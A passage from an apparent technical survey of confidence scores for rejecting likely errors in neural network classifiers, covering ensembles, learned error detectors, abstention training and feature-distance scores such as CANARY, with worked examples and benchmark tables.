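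2. Freeze $U$ and $V$, and give each member its own copy of $\Sigma$, with random changes of about 1%. Each member also gets its own bias terms and final layer.
3. Train all the members together, then average their softmax outputs at test time.

For an ensemble of eight BERT-base members, this adds 1.0% to the number of parameters, compared with 10.3% for a LoRA ensemble and 700% for a deep ensemble. The two smaller ensembles both took 21.9 milliseconds per input, barely less than eight separate networks run in turn, so they save memory but almost no test-time computation.

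The results below are for vision transformers, with four members in each ensemble. Flowers102 contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower and has only 1,020 training examples.

| Method | Flowers102 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 86.3% | 82.1% | 6.2% |
| Single network, training only singular values | 91.8% | 82.6% | 1.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 85.4% | 3.9% |
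| LoRA ensemble | 94.6% | 88.2% | 1.1% |
| Singular value ensemble | 95.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Part of the singular value ensemble's advantage comes from how its members are trained. On Flowers102, a single network with only its singular values and related parameters trained gains 5.5 of the 9.1 percentage points, and on CIFAR-100 such a network is better calibrated than the whole ensemble. The method also needs a well-pretrained network. With random initial weights, it did worse than every alternative in the comparison because the frozen directions contained nothing useful.

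The singular value ensemble rejected errors about as well as the deep ensemble, with an AURC of 0.028 for both in the earlier table. Since the singular value ensemble also made slightly fewer errors, its ranking must have been slightly worse. The normalized AURC, calculated from the accuracies and AURCs in that table, is about 0.13 for the singular value ensemble and 0.12 for the deep ensemble, a difference too small to mean much in a single run. The comparison doesn't include a single network, so it doesn't show how much either ensemble improved rejection.

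Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki summarise an ensemble's softmax outputs for each input with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. They fit it by matching the means and variances of the members' outputs, then reject the inputs whose fitted distributions have the largest total variance. They report that this equals or improves on evidential deep learning, in which a single network learns to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Evidential training is sensitive to the choice of loss function and can fail altogether. Fitting the distribution afterwards avoids that problem but still requires training the whole ensemble.

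The variance score has the same weakness as mutual information. With two classes, the fitted distribution has exactly the same variance as the members' outputs, so image 1 from the earlier example gets a variance of zero and image 2 gets 0.314. An input on which all members give 0.55 would also get a variance of zero and count as perfectly reliable. An improvement over evidential networks therefore doesn't show that the fitted variance is better than the averaged response, which the same ensemble provides without any fitting.

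## Scores learned during or after training

Every score described so far uses a fixed formula with at most one or two settings to tune. Other methods learn from examples what a mistake looks like. An error detector is a second model trained to predict where a finished classifier goes wrong, without changing the classifier's predictions. Abstention training changes the classifier itself by training one network to both classify and abstain.

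### ConfidNet

Softmax response is often high even when the prediction is wrong. Corbière, Thome and colleagues point out in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) that the probability the network gives to the true class would separate errors from correct predictions much better. The prediction must be right if this probability is above 1/2, because no other class can have more, and wrong if it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, because some other class must have more.

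Nobody knows the true class at test time, so Corbière and colleagues train a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate this probability:

1. Train the classifier as usual and freeze it.
2. For each training input $x_i$ with true class $y_i$, record $p_{y_i}(x_i)$, the softmax output for the true class.
3. Attach five new layers to the classifier's last hidden layer. They end in a single number $\hat c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Train them to minimize

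$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\hat c(x_i) - p_{y_i}(x_i)\big)^2.$$

4. Copy the classifier's earlier layers and fine-tune the copy together with the new layers. The original still makes the predictions.

Suppose a training photograph shows a cat, and the classifier outputs 0.3 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The classifier wrongly predicts dog, with a softmax response of 0.6, but ConfidNet's target is 0.3, the probability for cat. If ConfidNet outputs 0.55, its squared error is 0.0625, and the next training step lowers its output for photographs like this one. If the photograph had shown a dog, the target would have been 0.6, the same as the softmax response.

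The target therefore differs from softmax response only on errors. On correct predictions, ConfidNet learns to reproduce a number that the classifier already provides.

With unlimited data, ConfidNet's best output for an input would be the average target, $\sum_k q_k p_k$, where $q_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $p_k$ is the classifier's softmax output for that class. If the softmax outputs are accurate, this equals $\sum_k p_k^2$, which ranks inputs in the same order as the negative Gini index. ConfidNet can therefore improve on the classifier's own scores only where the softmax outputs are inaccurate, and it needs examples of the classifier's errors to learn where those inaccuracies are.

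Corbière and colleagues got worse results on CIFAR-10 and on street scenes when they trained ConfidNet on right-or-wrong labels instead of the true-class probability. Those labels would seem the more direct target, because Chow's rule ranks inputs by the probability that the prediction is right. Corbière and colleagues suspect that the true-class probability is more informative when errors are scarce, since a narrow miss and a complete blunder have different true-class probabilities but the same right-or-wrong label.

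Their main metric, AUPR-Error, is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors. It is high if most of the lowest-confidence predictions are wrong.

| Dataset | AUPR-Error, softmax response | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet | AUROC, softmax response | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.7% | 57.4% | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.2% | 50.7% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
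| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 48.5% | 50.5% | 84.4% | 85.0% |

The MNIST row is for a network with one hidden layer. ConfidNet did better than softmax response in every row, but raised failure AUROC by less than one percentage point each time. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout also reached 92.1% without a second network to train. The softmax response scores were computed without tuning the temperature.

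### Too few errors to learn from

An accurate network makes few mistakes on its own training data, so an error detector has few examples to learn from. Those mistakes may also differ from the ones the network makes on new data. A network that has nearly memorized its training photographs probably still fails on the strangest or mislabelled ones, whereas it also fails on ordinary photographs when they are new.

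Held-out data contains more typical errors, but setting data aside for the detector leaves less to train the classifier. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data, AUPR-Error fell from 57.3% to 33.4% for the MNIST network in the table and from 49.9% to 48.9% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and SVHN, ConfidNet now did worse than softmax response. AUPR-Error improved only on CIFAR-100, from 73.7% to 73.9%.

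The number of errors helps explain the difference. The CIFAR-100 network classified 95.6% of its training photographs and 66.0% of the held-out ones correctly, so it made about 2,000 errors on 45,000 training photographs and about 1,700 on only 5,000 held-out ones. The MNIST networks were right more than 97% of the time on both training and held-out digits, so each made fewer than 180 errors on 6,000 held-out digits. Held-out data is therefore most useful to a detector when the classifier is inaccurate.

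### RED

In *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020) object that ConfidNet is an ordinary neural network, so it may give an unfamiliar input an arbitrary score with no sign that the score is unreliable. Their method, RED, starts from softmax response and learns only a correction to it.

RED gives each training prediction a target of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The residual is the target minus the softmax response, so a wrong prediction with a softmax response of 0.9 has a residual of −0.9, and a right one has a residual of 0.1. RED estimates the residual for a new input with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from the values at similar training points. The model also gives a variance, which is large when no similar points exist. Two inputs are similar if both their features and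 their softmax outputs are close. The confidence score is the softmax response plus the estimated residual. For example, an input with a softmax response of 0.9 and an estimated residual of −0.3 has a score of 0.6.

Far from the training data, the estimated residual shrinks towards zero and the score returns to softmax response, so RED rarely performs worse than softmax response. Qiu and Miikkulainen tested it on 122 datasets, most of them small, and measured average precision for finding errors, which is closely related to AUPR-Error. RED was significantly better than softmax response on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none. It was better on 61 and worse on one by failure AUROC. RED can't learn anything if the classifier makes no errors on the data available for training it.

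The improvement on image classifiers was smaller. The table gives the average precision for finding errors.

| Score | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 47.1% | 48.8% | 71.8% |
| Entropy | 47.9% | 48.1% | 73.0% |
| ConfidNet | 45.8% | 48.3% | 72.1% |
| RED | 49.9% | 52.5% | 73.4% |

Entropy, which needs no training, achieved almost three-quarters of RED's improvement on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet did worse than softmax response on CIFAR-10, although Corbière and colleagues had reported a clear gain there. The results may differ because Qiu and Miikkulainen gave every detector only the logits, to compare them on equal terms, whereas ConfidNet normally uses the richer features of the last hidden layer.

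### Relative uncertainty

Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, learn which confusions between classes are warning signs. The Gini index treats all pairs of classes alike. Their measure gives each pair a weight $d_{ij}$:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j.$$

A high value means high uncertainty. If the weight $d_{ij}$ is 1 for every pair of different classes and 0 otherwise, the score is the Gini index. Suppose the softmax outputs are 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog on one photograph, and 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for fox on another. Any fixed, symmetric formula that uses only these outputs gives both photographs the same score. If the weight is 1 for cat and dog but 0.2 for cat and fox, the uncertainty is 0.42 for the first photograph and 0.084 for the second.

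The weights have an exact solution, so there is no second network to train. Up to a constant factor,

$$d_{ij} = \max\!\Big(0,\; \lambda\, E[p_i p_j \mid \text{wrong}] - (1-\lambda)\, E[p_i p_j \mid \text{right}]\Big) \quad \text{for } i \ne j.$$

A pair of classes gets a large weight if the network often splits its probability between them when it is wrong, and seldom does so when it is right. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances the average over wrong predictions against the average over right ones.

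Dadalto and colleagues avoid the shortage of training errors by learning the weights from part of the test set, which they leave out of the evaluation. They report that hundreds or a few thousand labelled examples are enough. But the number of weights grows quickly with the number of classes, from 45 for ten to 4,950 for 100.

One paper compares its own measure with plain softmax response and with two other scores whose temperatures were tuned. The measure had the lowest share of errors accepted, at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, in 11 of 20 combinations of dataset, network and training method. The failure AUROCs were similar for all methods, so the AUGRCs must be similar too, since AUGRC is a fixed function of AUROC for a given classifier. The benefit is therefore confined to particular thresholds, and a user who needs a different one can't count on it.

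### Inputs from a different source

An error detector learns how a classifier fails on one kind of data, and the classifier may fail differently on other data. Dadalto and colleagues report that their measure also does well when the training and test data come from different distributions. RED's correction fades on unfamiliar inputs, so its score should be only about as good there as softmax response.

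RED gives one number for finding ordinary mistakes and a variance that is more useful for detecting such foreign inputs. Qiu and Miikkulainen mixed random noise into the test sets of 125 datasets, and the variance detected it significantly better than softmax response on 101 of them and worse on nine. When they showed images of house numbers to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the variance raised the average precision for detecting them from 83.0% to 86.3%.

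### Deep Gamblers

Abstention training doesn't need a separate collection of errors, because the network learns to abstain while it is still making many mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a horse race. A gambler splits a stake of 1 between $K$ horses and a reserve. The winning horse pays $o$ times the amount bet on it, and the gambler keeps the reserve. The network has $K+1$ softmax outputs, of which the last, $p_{K+1}$, is the reserve. For one training example with true class $y$, the loss is

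$$-\ln\!\left(p_y + \frac{p_{K+1}}{o}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets rewards probability on the true class. The second gives partial credit for abstaining. This credit falls as the payoff $o$ rises, so a high payoff encourages the network to predict a class rather than abstain. Liu and colleagues show that $o$ must lie between 1 and $K$, since otherwise the gambler should always reserve everything or nothing.

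Suppose the photograph shows a cat, $o = 2$, and the outputs are 0.2 for cat, 0.5 for dog, 0.1 for fox and 0.2 for abstaining. The loss is $-\ln(0.2 + 0.2/2) = 1.20$. Moving 0.4 from dog to abstaining would reduce the loss to 0.69, and moving it to cat instead would reduce the loss to 0.36.

The gradient determines which of these the network learns. It is the same as in ordinary training with a label split in proportion to the two terms in the brackets. Here the terms are 0.2 and 0.1, so the label is two-thirds "cat" and one-third "abstain". If the network had given cat only 0.02 and dog 0.68, the label would be one-sixth "cat" and five-sixths "abstain". The network therefore learns to abstain on inputs where it can't give the right answer much probability, and learns the right answer on the rest.

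Early in training, the network can get almost no answers right, so it may learn to abstain on every input. On CIFAR-10, this happened with every payoff below 6.3. To use lower payoffs, Liu and colleagues trained with the ordinary loss for the first 100 passes through the data.

At test time, they reject the inputs with the highest $p_{K+1}$. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a different rule, which accepts a prediction if $o$ times the largest class probability exceeds $p_{K+1}$. The two rules can rank inputs differently. An input with probability 0.60 on its top class and 0.30 on abstaining ranks below one with 0.45 and 0.25 under the first rule, but above it under the second.

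### SelectiveNet

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains a network for a coverage that the user chooses beforehand. The network's shared layers feed three heads, which are small sets of final layers. The prediction head classifies the input. The selection head outputs a number $g$ between 0 and 1, which serves as the confidence score. The auxiliary head also classifies the input, but only during training.

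Let $\ell_i$ be the prediction head's loss on example $i$, $\ell'_i$ the auxiliary head's loss, and $\bar g$ the average of $g$ over the batch. For a target coverage $c$, the training loss is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{\sum_i g_i \ell_i}{\sum_i g_i} + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \bar g)^2\right] + \frac12 \cdot \frac1N \sum_i \ell'_i.$$

The fraction is the average loss weighted by $g$, so examples that the network is likely to reject count for less. The network could reduce this average by accepting only the easiest examples, so the next term adds a penalty when coverage falls below the target. The last term trains the shared layers on every example. Without it, the network might overfit to an easy subset selected early in training.

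We can trace the effect on one photograph by differentiating the part in square brackets. Write $R$ for the weighted average loss. Apart from a factor of $1/N$, the derivative with respect to $g_i$ when coverage is below the target is

$$\frac{\ell_i - R}{\bar g} - 2\lambda(c - \bar g).$$

Suppose $R = 0.20$, the target is 0.80 and coverage is 0.79, with $\lambda = 32$ as in the paper. For a hard photograph with a loss of 1.5, the result is $1.65 - 0.64 = 1.01$. This is positive, so training lowers its $g$. For an easy one with a loss of 0.05, the result is −0.83, so training raises its $g$. The two effects balance at a loss of about 0.71, or a true-class probability of 0.49. The selection head therefore learns whether the true-class probability is above or below a cut-off, which is close to ConfidNet's target.

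Coverage on new data doesn't exactly match the target set in training. A network trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10 accepted 77.3% of the test photographs. Resetting the threshold on held-out inputs solves this, and those inputs don't need labels because coverage is just the share of inputs accepted.

Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that training for a specific coverage is an advantage, but their results support this only in part. At 80% coverage, a network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.79%, compared with 0.86% for the network trained for 80%. At 85% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 1.35%, compared with 1.43% for the one trained for 85%. The difference was larger at 70% coverage and favored the network trained for 70%, which had an error rate of 0.32%, compared with 0.51% for the one trained for 90%.

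### Self-adaptive training

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, developed their method for mislabelled training data and adapted it to abstention. Like Deep Gamblers, it adds an abstention output, but it decides how much each example should count towards abstaining from the network's record on that example. The loss for one example is

$$-\big[t \ln p_y + (1-t) \ln p_{K+1}\big].$$

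The target $t$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary training. After a delay, each pass through the data replaces $t$ with $\alpha t + (1-\alpha)p_y$. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, the delay lets the network learn the ordinary task first. With $\alpha = 0.9$, if the network keeps giving an example's labelled class a probability of 0.1, the example's target falls to 0.41 after ten passes. By then, the loss puts more weight on abstaining than on the label.

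### What the original papers reported

The three papers used the same kind of network, VGG16, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of accepted predictions that were wrong.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
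| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

At 80% coverage on a set of cat and dog photographs, SelectiveNet reduced the error rate from 0.68% to 0.35%, and self-adaptive training reduced it to 0.15%. At 90% coverage on SVHN, Deep Gamblers reduced the error rate from 0.89% to 0.76%.

These differences come from small numbers of photographs. At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, about 84 of the accepted predictions were wrong with softmax response and about 53 with Deep Gamblers. On the cats and dogs task, the error rate fell from 0.68% to 0.15%, or from about 27 errors to six. Liu and colleagues found that the payoff that performed best on their validation data for this task was among the worst on the test data.

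The baseline also had less tuning. Liu and colleagues tried 40 payoffs on CIFAR-10, while all three papers use the softmax response results that Geifman and El-Yaniv got from an ordinary network. Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training had fewer errors than the baseline even at 100% coverage, where the confidence score has no effect. The identical entries for SelectiveNet and softmax response at 100% apparently describe one ordinary network, so they can't be used to tell whether SelectiveNet's own classifiers were more accurate.

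### Softmax response after abstention training

All these comparisons compared a learned score on a specially trained network with softmax response on an ordinary one. Both the training and the score differed, so we can't tell which change produced the improvement.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues separated the effect of abstention training from that of the learned score. They trained networks with the abstention methods, then discarded the learned score and ranked the predictions by softmax response on the same network. Softmax response did better by a clear margin on every dataset and at every coverage they tested, with no extra computation. Both scores ranked the same predictions, so a difference in accuracy can't explain this result. Feng and colleagues concluded that abstention training helps by producing a better classifier, not through its selection mechanism. They improved the results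 further by adding a training term that favors low-entropy outputs.

For Deep Gamblers, the mathematics suggests why the learned score adds so little. Suppose the gambler knows the true probabilities, and the most likely horse wins with probability $q_1$. If the gambler reserves $r$ and bets the rest on that horse, the expected logarithm of the final wealth is

$$q_1 \ln\big(o(1-r) + r\big) + (1-q_1)\ln r.$$

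Setting the derivative to zero gives the best reserve,

$$r = \frac{o}{o-1}\,(1 - q_1),$$

or 1 if this exceeds 1. For payoffs up to 2, betting on any other horse as well never helps. (The best CIFAR-10 network had a payoff of 2.2, where it occasionally does.) The ideal abstention score is then just a decreasing function of $q_1$, the quantity that softmax response already estimates. The extra output has to learn the same ranking again, and any mistakes it makes in doing so can only hurt.

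Liu and colleagues had themselves suggested that the learned score was not the core of their method. They noted that one can calculate the best reserve from the class probabilities without training, and attributed the benefit to better internal features. On SVHN, their network made slightly more errors than the ordinary one at full coverage (3.24% against 3.21%) but fewer at 90% coverage, so better features need not mean higher accuracy. If Feng and colleagues' finding applies there too, the training improved how well the class probabilities themselves rank the errors.

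The same separation is possible for later methods. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) still describes SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers by their learned selection mechanisms. Anyone who trains a network in either way can compute softmax response from its class outputs with no extra work. A new learned score should have to outperform softmax response from both that network and an ordinary one.

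## Scores from distances in feature space

In its final step, a classifier computes the logits as weighted sums of a list of numbers, the last-layer features:

$$z = W\phi(x) + b.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of features, $W$ is a table of trained weights with one row per class, and $b$ is a list of constants. ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, has 768 features. Softmax response reduces them to one number, so inputs with very different features can get the same score. A distance-based score uses the features themselves to measure how close an input is to the training examples.

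Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe the loss of information geometrically. At any input, softmax response changes fastest along one direction in feature space, and a tiny move along any of the 767 perpendicular directions leaves the score the same. But this is true of every single-number score, including a distance. The geometric description shows that the features contain further information, but only experiments can show whether that information helps to find errors. Some networks lose information even earlier. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits on ImageNet, so at least 1,048 directions have no effect on any logit.

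### Three ways to measure distance

The trust score, from Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compares two distances:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}.$$

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example, after removing a fraction of examples that lie in sparse regions and may be outliers. A trust score below 1 means the input lies closer to another class than to the one the network predicted.

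The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of points. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how examples spread around their class averages. The score is

$$M(x) = -\min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

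This is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average, with each direction measured relative to the usual spread along it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the features of each class are Gaussian and found that they are not. Its score makes no assumption about their distribution. It rescales every feature list to length 1 and takes minus the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example of any class, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

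Suppose a network has two features and eight training examples. The cats are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the dogs are at (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The class averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so the Mahalanobis score uses ordinary squared distance. If the two classes are equally common and Gaussian with these averages and covariance $\Sigma$, the true probability of "cat" is $1/(1 + e^{-4\phi_1})$, where $\phi_1$ is the first feature. Suppose the softmax output equals this probability. The network predicts "cat" for all three inputs below.

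| Input | Features | Softmax response | Trust score | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour ($k=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the classes | (0.1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.10 | −3.6 | −1.35 |
| On the far side of the cats | (4.5, 0) | 1.00 | 3.10 | −6.3 | −1.80 |
| Far from both classes | (1, 6) | 0.98 | 1.08 | −37 | −5.00 |

The third input is unlike anything in the training data, but softmax response is almost as high for it as for the obvious cat. All three distance scores rank it last. On the other two inputs, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores go wrong. They put the near coin toss ahead of a prediction that is almost certainly right. (The example leaves out the rescaling to length 1, which would move these two inputs to the same point.)

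### Why familiar inputs can still be wrong

The example is not a freak case. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the squared Mahalanobis distances to the predicted class and to the runner-up. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and equally common, then

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \tfrac12 (D_2 - D_1).$$

For the input between the classes, the distances are 3.61 and 4.41, and half the difference is 0.4. For the obvious cat, they are 6.25 and 42.25, and half the difference is 18. The chance of an error depends on this difference, but the Mahalanobis score uses only $D_1$. So even if its assumptions hold exactly, it is worse at ranking ordinary errors than a softmax response computed from the same Gaussians. The trust score uses both distances, so it is better suited to finding errors.

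Lee and colleagues designed their score for a different task, detecting foreign inputs and images altered to fool the network. Softmax response can be high for both if they lie far from the boundary between classes. In one test, with thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, softmax response rejected 32% of foreign images of house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score rejected 55%. Combining distances from several layers and slightly adjusting each input raised the Mahalanobis score's rejection rate to 96%. Sun and colleagues used the same kind of threshold with five foreign datasets. On average, softmax response rejected 42% of the foreign images, the Mahalanobis score 62% and the nearest-neighbour score 71%.

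A score that does better on such tests can be worse at finding errors. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that a score can improve its out-of-distribution results either by giving foreign inputs lower values or by giving misclassified familiar inputs higher values, because the test counts those as familiar. A user who wants to reject errors needs the misclassified inputs to get lower values.

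They demonstrate this with the energy score, $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$, on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Energy was better than softmax response at distinguishing ImageNet photographs from foreign photographs of plants and animals. But when only the correctly classified ImageNet photographs were included, the AUROC was 94.1% for energy and 94.2% for softmax response. The apparent improvement came from ranking the network's errors closer to its correct predictions. For detecting ordinary errors, the failure AUROC was 82.1% for energy and 90.4% for softmax response. ViM, which combines energy with a measure of unusual features, scored 80.6%, and that measure alone scored 47.6%, slightly worse than chance.

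Shin and Kim tested how well the three distances detect errors under distribution shift. They used 77 test sets per network: 75 corrupted versions of ImageNet, ImageNet-A (natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) and ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet objects). The table gives the average failure AUROC.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
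| Softmax response | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Trust score | 82.6% | 83.6% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |

The trust score comes closest to softmax response on every network, as expected from the argument about $D_1$ and $D_2$. Across five networks, it matched or beat softmax response on 130 of 385 test sets by excess AURC, but on only 17 by failure AUROC. Since AURC puts more weight on confident errors, the trust score may be relatively good at the top of the ranking.

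Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score beat the classifier's own confidence on five small datasets, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The advantage shrank as they trained a digit classifier to higher accuracy. They found little or no improvement on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. They also prove that, under some assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. The theorem doesn't help to find the errors that even the best possible classifier makes where the classes overlap.

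### Adding a distance to softmax response

A distance that ranks errors badly could still detect some errors that softmax response misses, but it is hard to use the distance without worsening softmax response's ranking.

SIRC, the method that Xia and Bouganis propose, uses a second score only when it is unusually low. This can be the total size of the features, or minus the size of the part of them that lies outside the main directions of the training data. Let $u$ be the number of standard deviations by which the second score lies above its average on familiar data. With softmax response as the main score, the combined uncertainty is

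$$(1 - p_1)\left(1 + e^{-(u+3)}\right).$$

The factor on the right is 1.05 for an input with an average second score, so the ranking stays close to that of softmax response. If the second score is six standard deviations below average, the factor is 21, and an input with a softmax response of 0.99 ranks about level with one that has a softmax response of 0.80 and an average second score.

With the second of these measures, SIRC raised the ResNet-50's average AUROC for separating foreign inputs from correct predictions from 91.0% to 92.6%. Its AUROC for detecting ordinary errors fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. SIRC is meant to preserve the ranking of ordinary errors rather than improve it, since Xia and Bouganis chose second scores that they did not expect to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

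### CANARY

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY (October 2026), aims to improve the ranking of errors itself. It needs no retraining:

1. Collect the features of all training examples that the network classifies correctly. Find their average $\mu$ and the 512 directions along which they vary most.
2. Subtract $\mu$ from the features of a new input and remove those 512 directions. The remainder is the residual $r(x)$, which has 256 dimensions for ViT-B/16.
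3. Measure the distance $d(x)$ from $r(x)$ to the 100th nearest residual among the correctly classified training examples of the predicted class.
4. Convert both scores to percentiles using correctly classified validation inputs. Let $s_m$ be the share of these inputs whose softmax response is no higher than the new input's, and $s_r$ the share whose distance is greater than $d(x)$. High values of both are good signs.
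5. Combine the percentiles with one weight $w$, chosen to maximize failure AUROC on ordinary validation data:

$$S(x) = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r.$$

(An input farther out than every validation example has $s_r = 0$, so the formula needs a small floor to avoid a score of minus infinity.)

The weight $w$ strongly affects the ranking. For example, an input might have a median softmax response ($s_m = 0.5$) but a residual more unusual than those of 99% of the validation inputs ($s_r = 0.01$). With $w = 0.95$, it ranks equal to an input with a typical residual ($s_r = 0.5$) and a softmax response at the 41st percentile. With $w = 0.70$, the equivalent softmax response falls to the 9th percentile.

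### What remains after the combination

Shin and Kim chose this design after a factorial experiment that independently varied how to compute the residual, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an input with its predicted class or with the whole training set. For ViT-B/16, comparing with the predicted class improved the distance's own failure AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. The choice of residual made a difference of 2.1 points, and the choice of distance 1.5.

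When they combined the distance with softmax response, the 5.6-point advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, and it was similarly small on other networks. Their explanation is that the distance to the predicted class mostly measures how clearly the input belongs to that class, which softmax response already measures. Testing distances only on their own can therefore greatly overstate how much they would add in practice.

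Comparing with the predicted class still helped on ImageNet-A, where the combination improved the ranking for every network. A distance to the whole training set made the ranking worse for ViT-B/16. One reason may be that classes with more widely spread residuals also have higher error rates (rank correlation 0.44 to 0.64, depending on the network), and a distance to the whole training set ignores these differences between classes.

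The experiment gives less support for removing the main directions, which Shin and Kim argue is necessary for a distance to add something new. When they varied the share of directions removed from none to 90%, the combined score's AUROC changed by at most 0.21 percentage points on any of the five main networks. They say the combination discards the redundant part anyway. If so, the removal mainly saves memory and computation.

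### How much CANARY gains

Across the five main networks, each with 77 test sets, CANARY matched or improved on softmax response in 382 of 385 cases by excess AURC and in 379 by failure AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.02 percentage points. SIRC with the residual measure matched or improved on softmax response in 289 cases by excess AURC and in 215 by failure AUROC, and its largest loss in AUROC was 3.9 percentage points.

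The gains were small on average. The table's first results column gives softmax response's failure AUROC on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the last two give averages over the 77 shifted test sets.

| Network | AUROC, ordinary photographs | Weight $w$ | AUROC under shift, softmax response → CANARY | Excess AURC under shift, softmax response → CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8% | 0.95 | 85.37% → 85.45% | 0.0582 → 0.0578 |
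| ResNet-50 | 87.6% | 0.95 | 83.89% → 84.01% | 0.0823 → 0.0813 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1% | 0.80 | 85.31% → 85.76% | 0.0614 → 0.0569 |
| Swin-B | 86.1% | 0.80 | 82.98% → 83.77% | 0.0742 → 0.0666 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8% | 0.70 | 83.18% → 84.06% | 0.0875 → 0.0780 |

Excess AURC fell by about 11% for EfficientNet-B4 but by less than 1% for ViT-B/16. Shin and Kim call this pattern the headroom law, meaning that CANARY adds less the better softmax response already ranks errors on ordinary data. The pattern also held for two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. Under shift, CANARY raised AUROC by 0.42 percentage points for the version with the weaker softmax response and by 0.08 for the other. On the larger ViT-L/16, softmax response was already close to the best this method could achieve, and CANARY ranked errors slightly worse than softmax response on 11 of the 77 test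 sets. The ranking was still far from perfect, as softmax response had an AUROC of only 88.4% on ordinary photographs with that model.

The count of 382 is less impressive for the networks with a weight of 0.95, because a score that is almost entirely softmax response can hardly do much worse than softmax response. The substantial gains came on ImageNet-R, where CANARY raised EfficientNet-B4's AUROC from 81.3% to 84.1%. But fDBD, which measures how far the features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries, beat CANARY on ImageNet-R for all five networks. On other test sets, fDBD fell as much as 6.6 points below softmax response, so CANARY is safer for a user who can't predict the shift.

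A simpler fix to softmax response might have worked as well as CANARY. CANARY helps most where softmax response ranks errors badly, and Cattelan and Silva showed that normalizing the logits can greatly improve the ranking for such networks. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other scores, but they didn't include logit normalization or softmax response with a tuned temperature, so it isn't clear how much of the gain requires features.

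Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY also can't detect a confident error on an input that looks typical of the wrong class, because the input's residual then lies close to those of correctly classified examples from that class. The method needs little storage or time, with about 0.6 gigabytes of stored residuals for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and 50 microseconds for a single input.

### ShiftGuard

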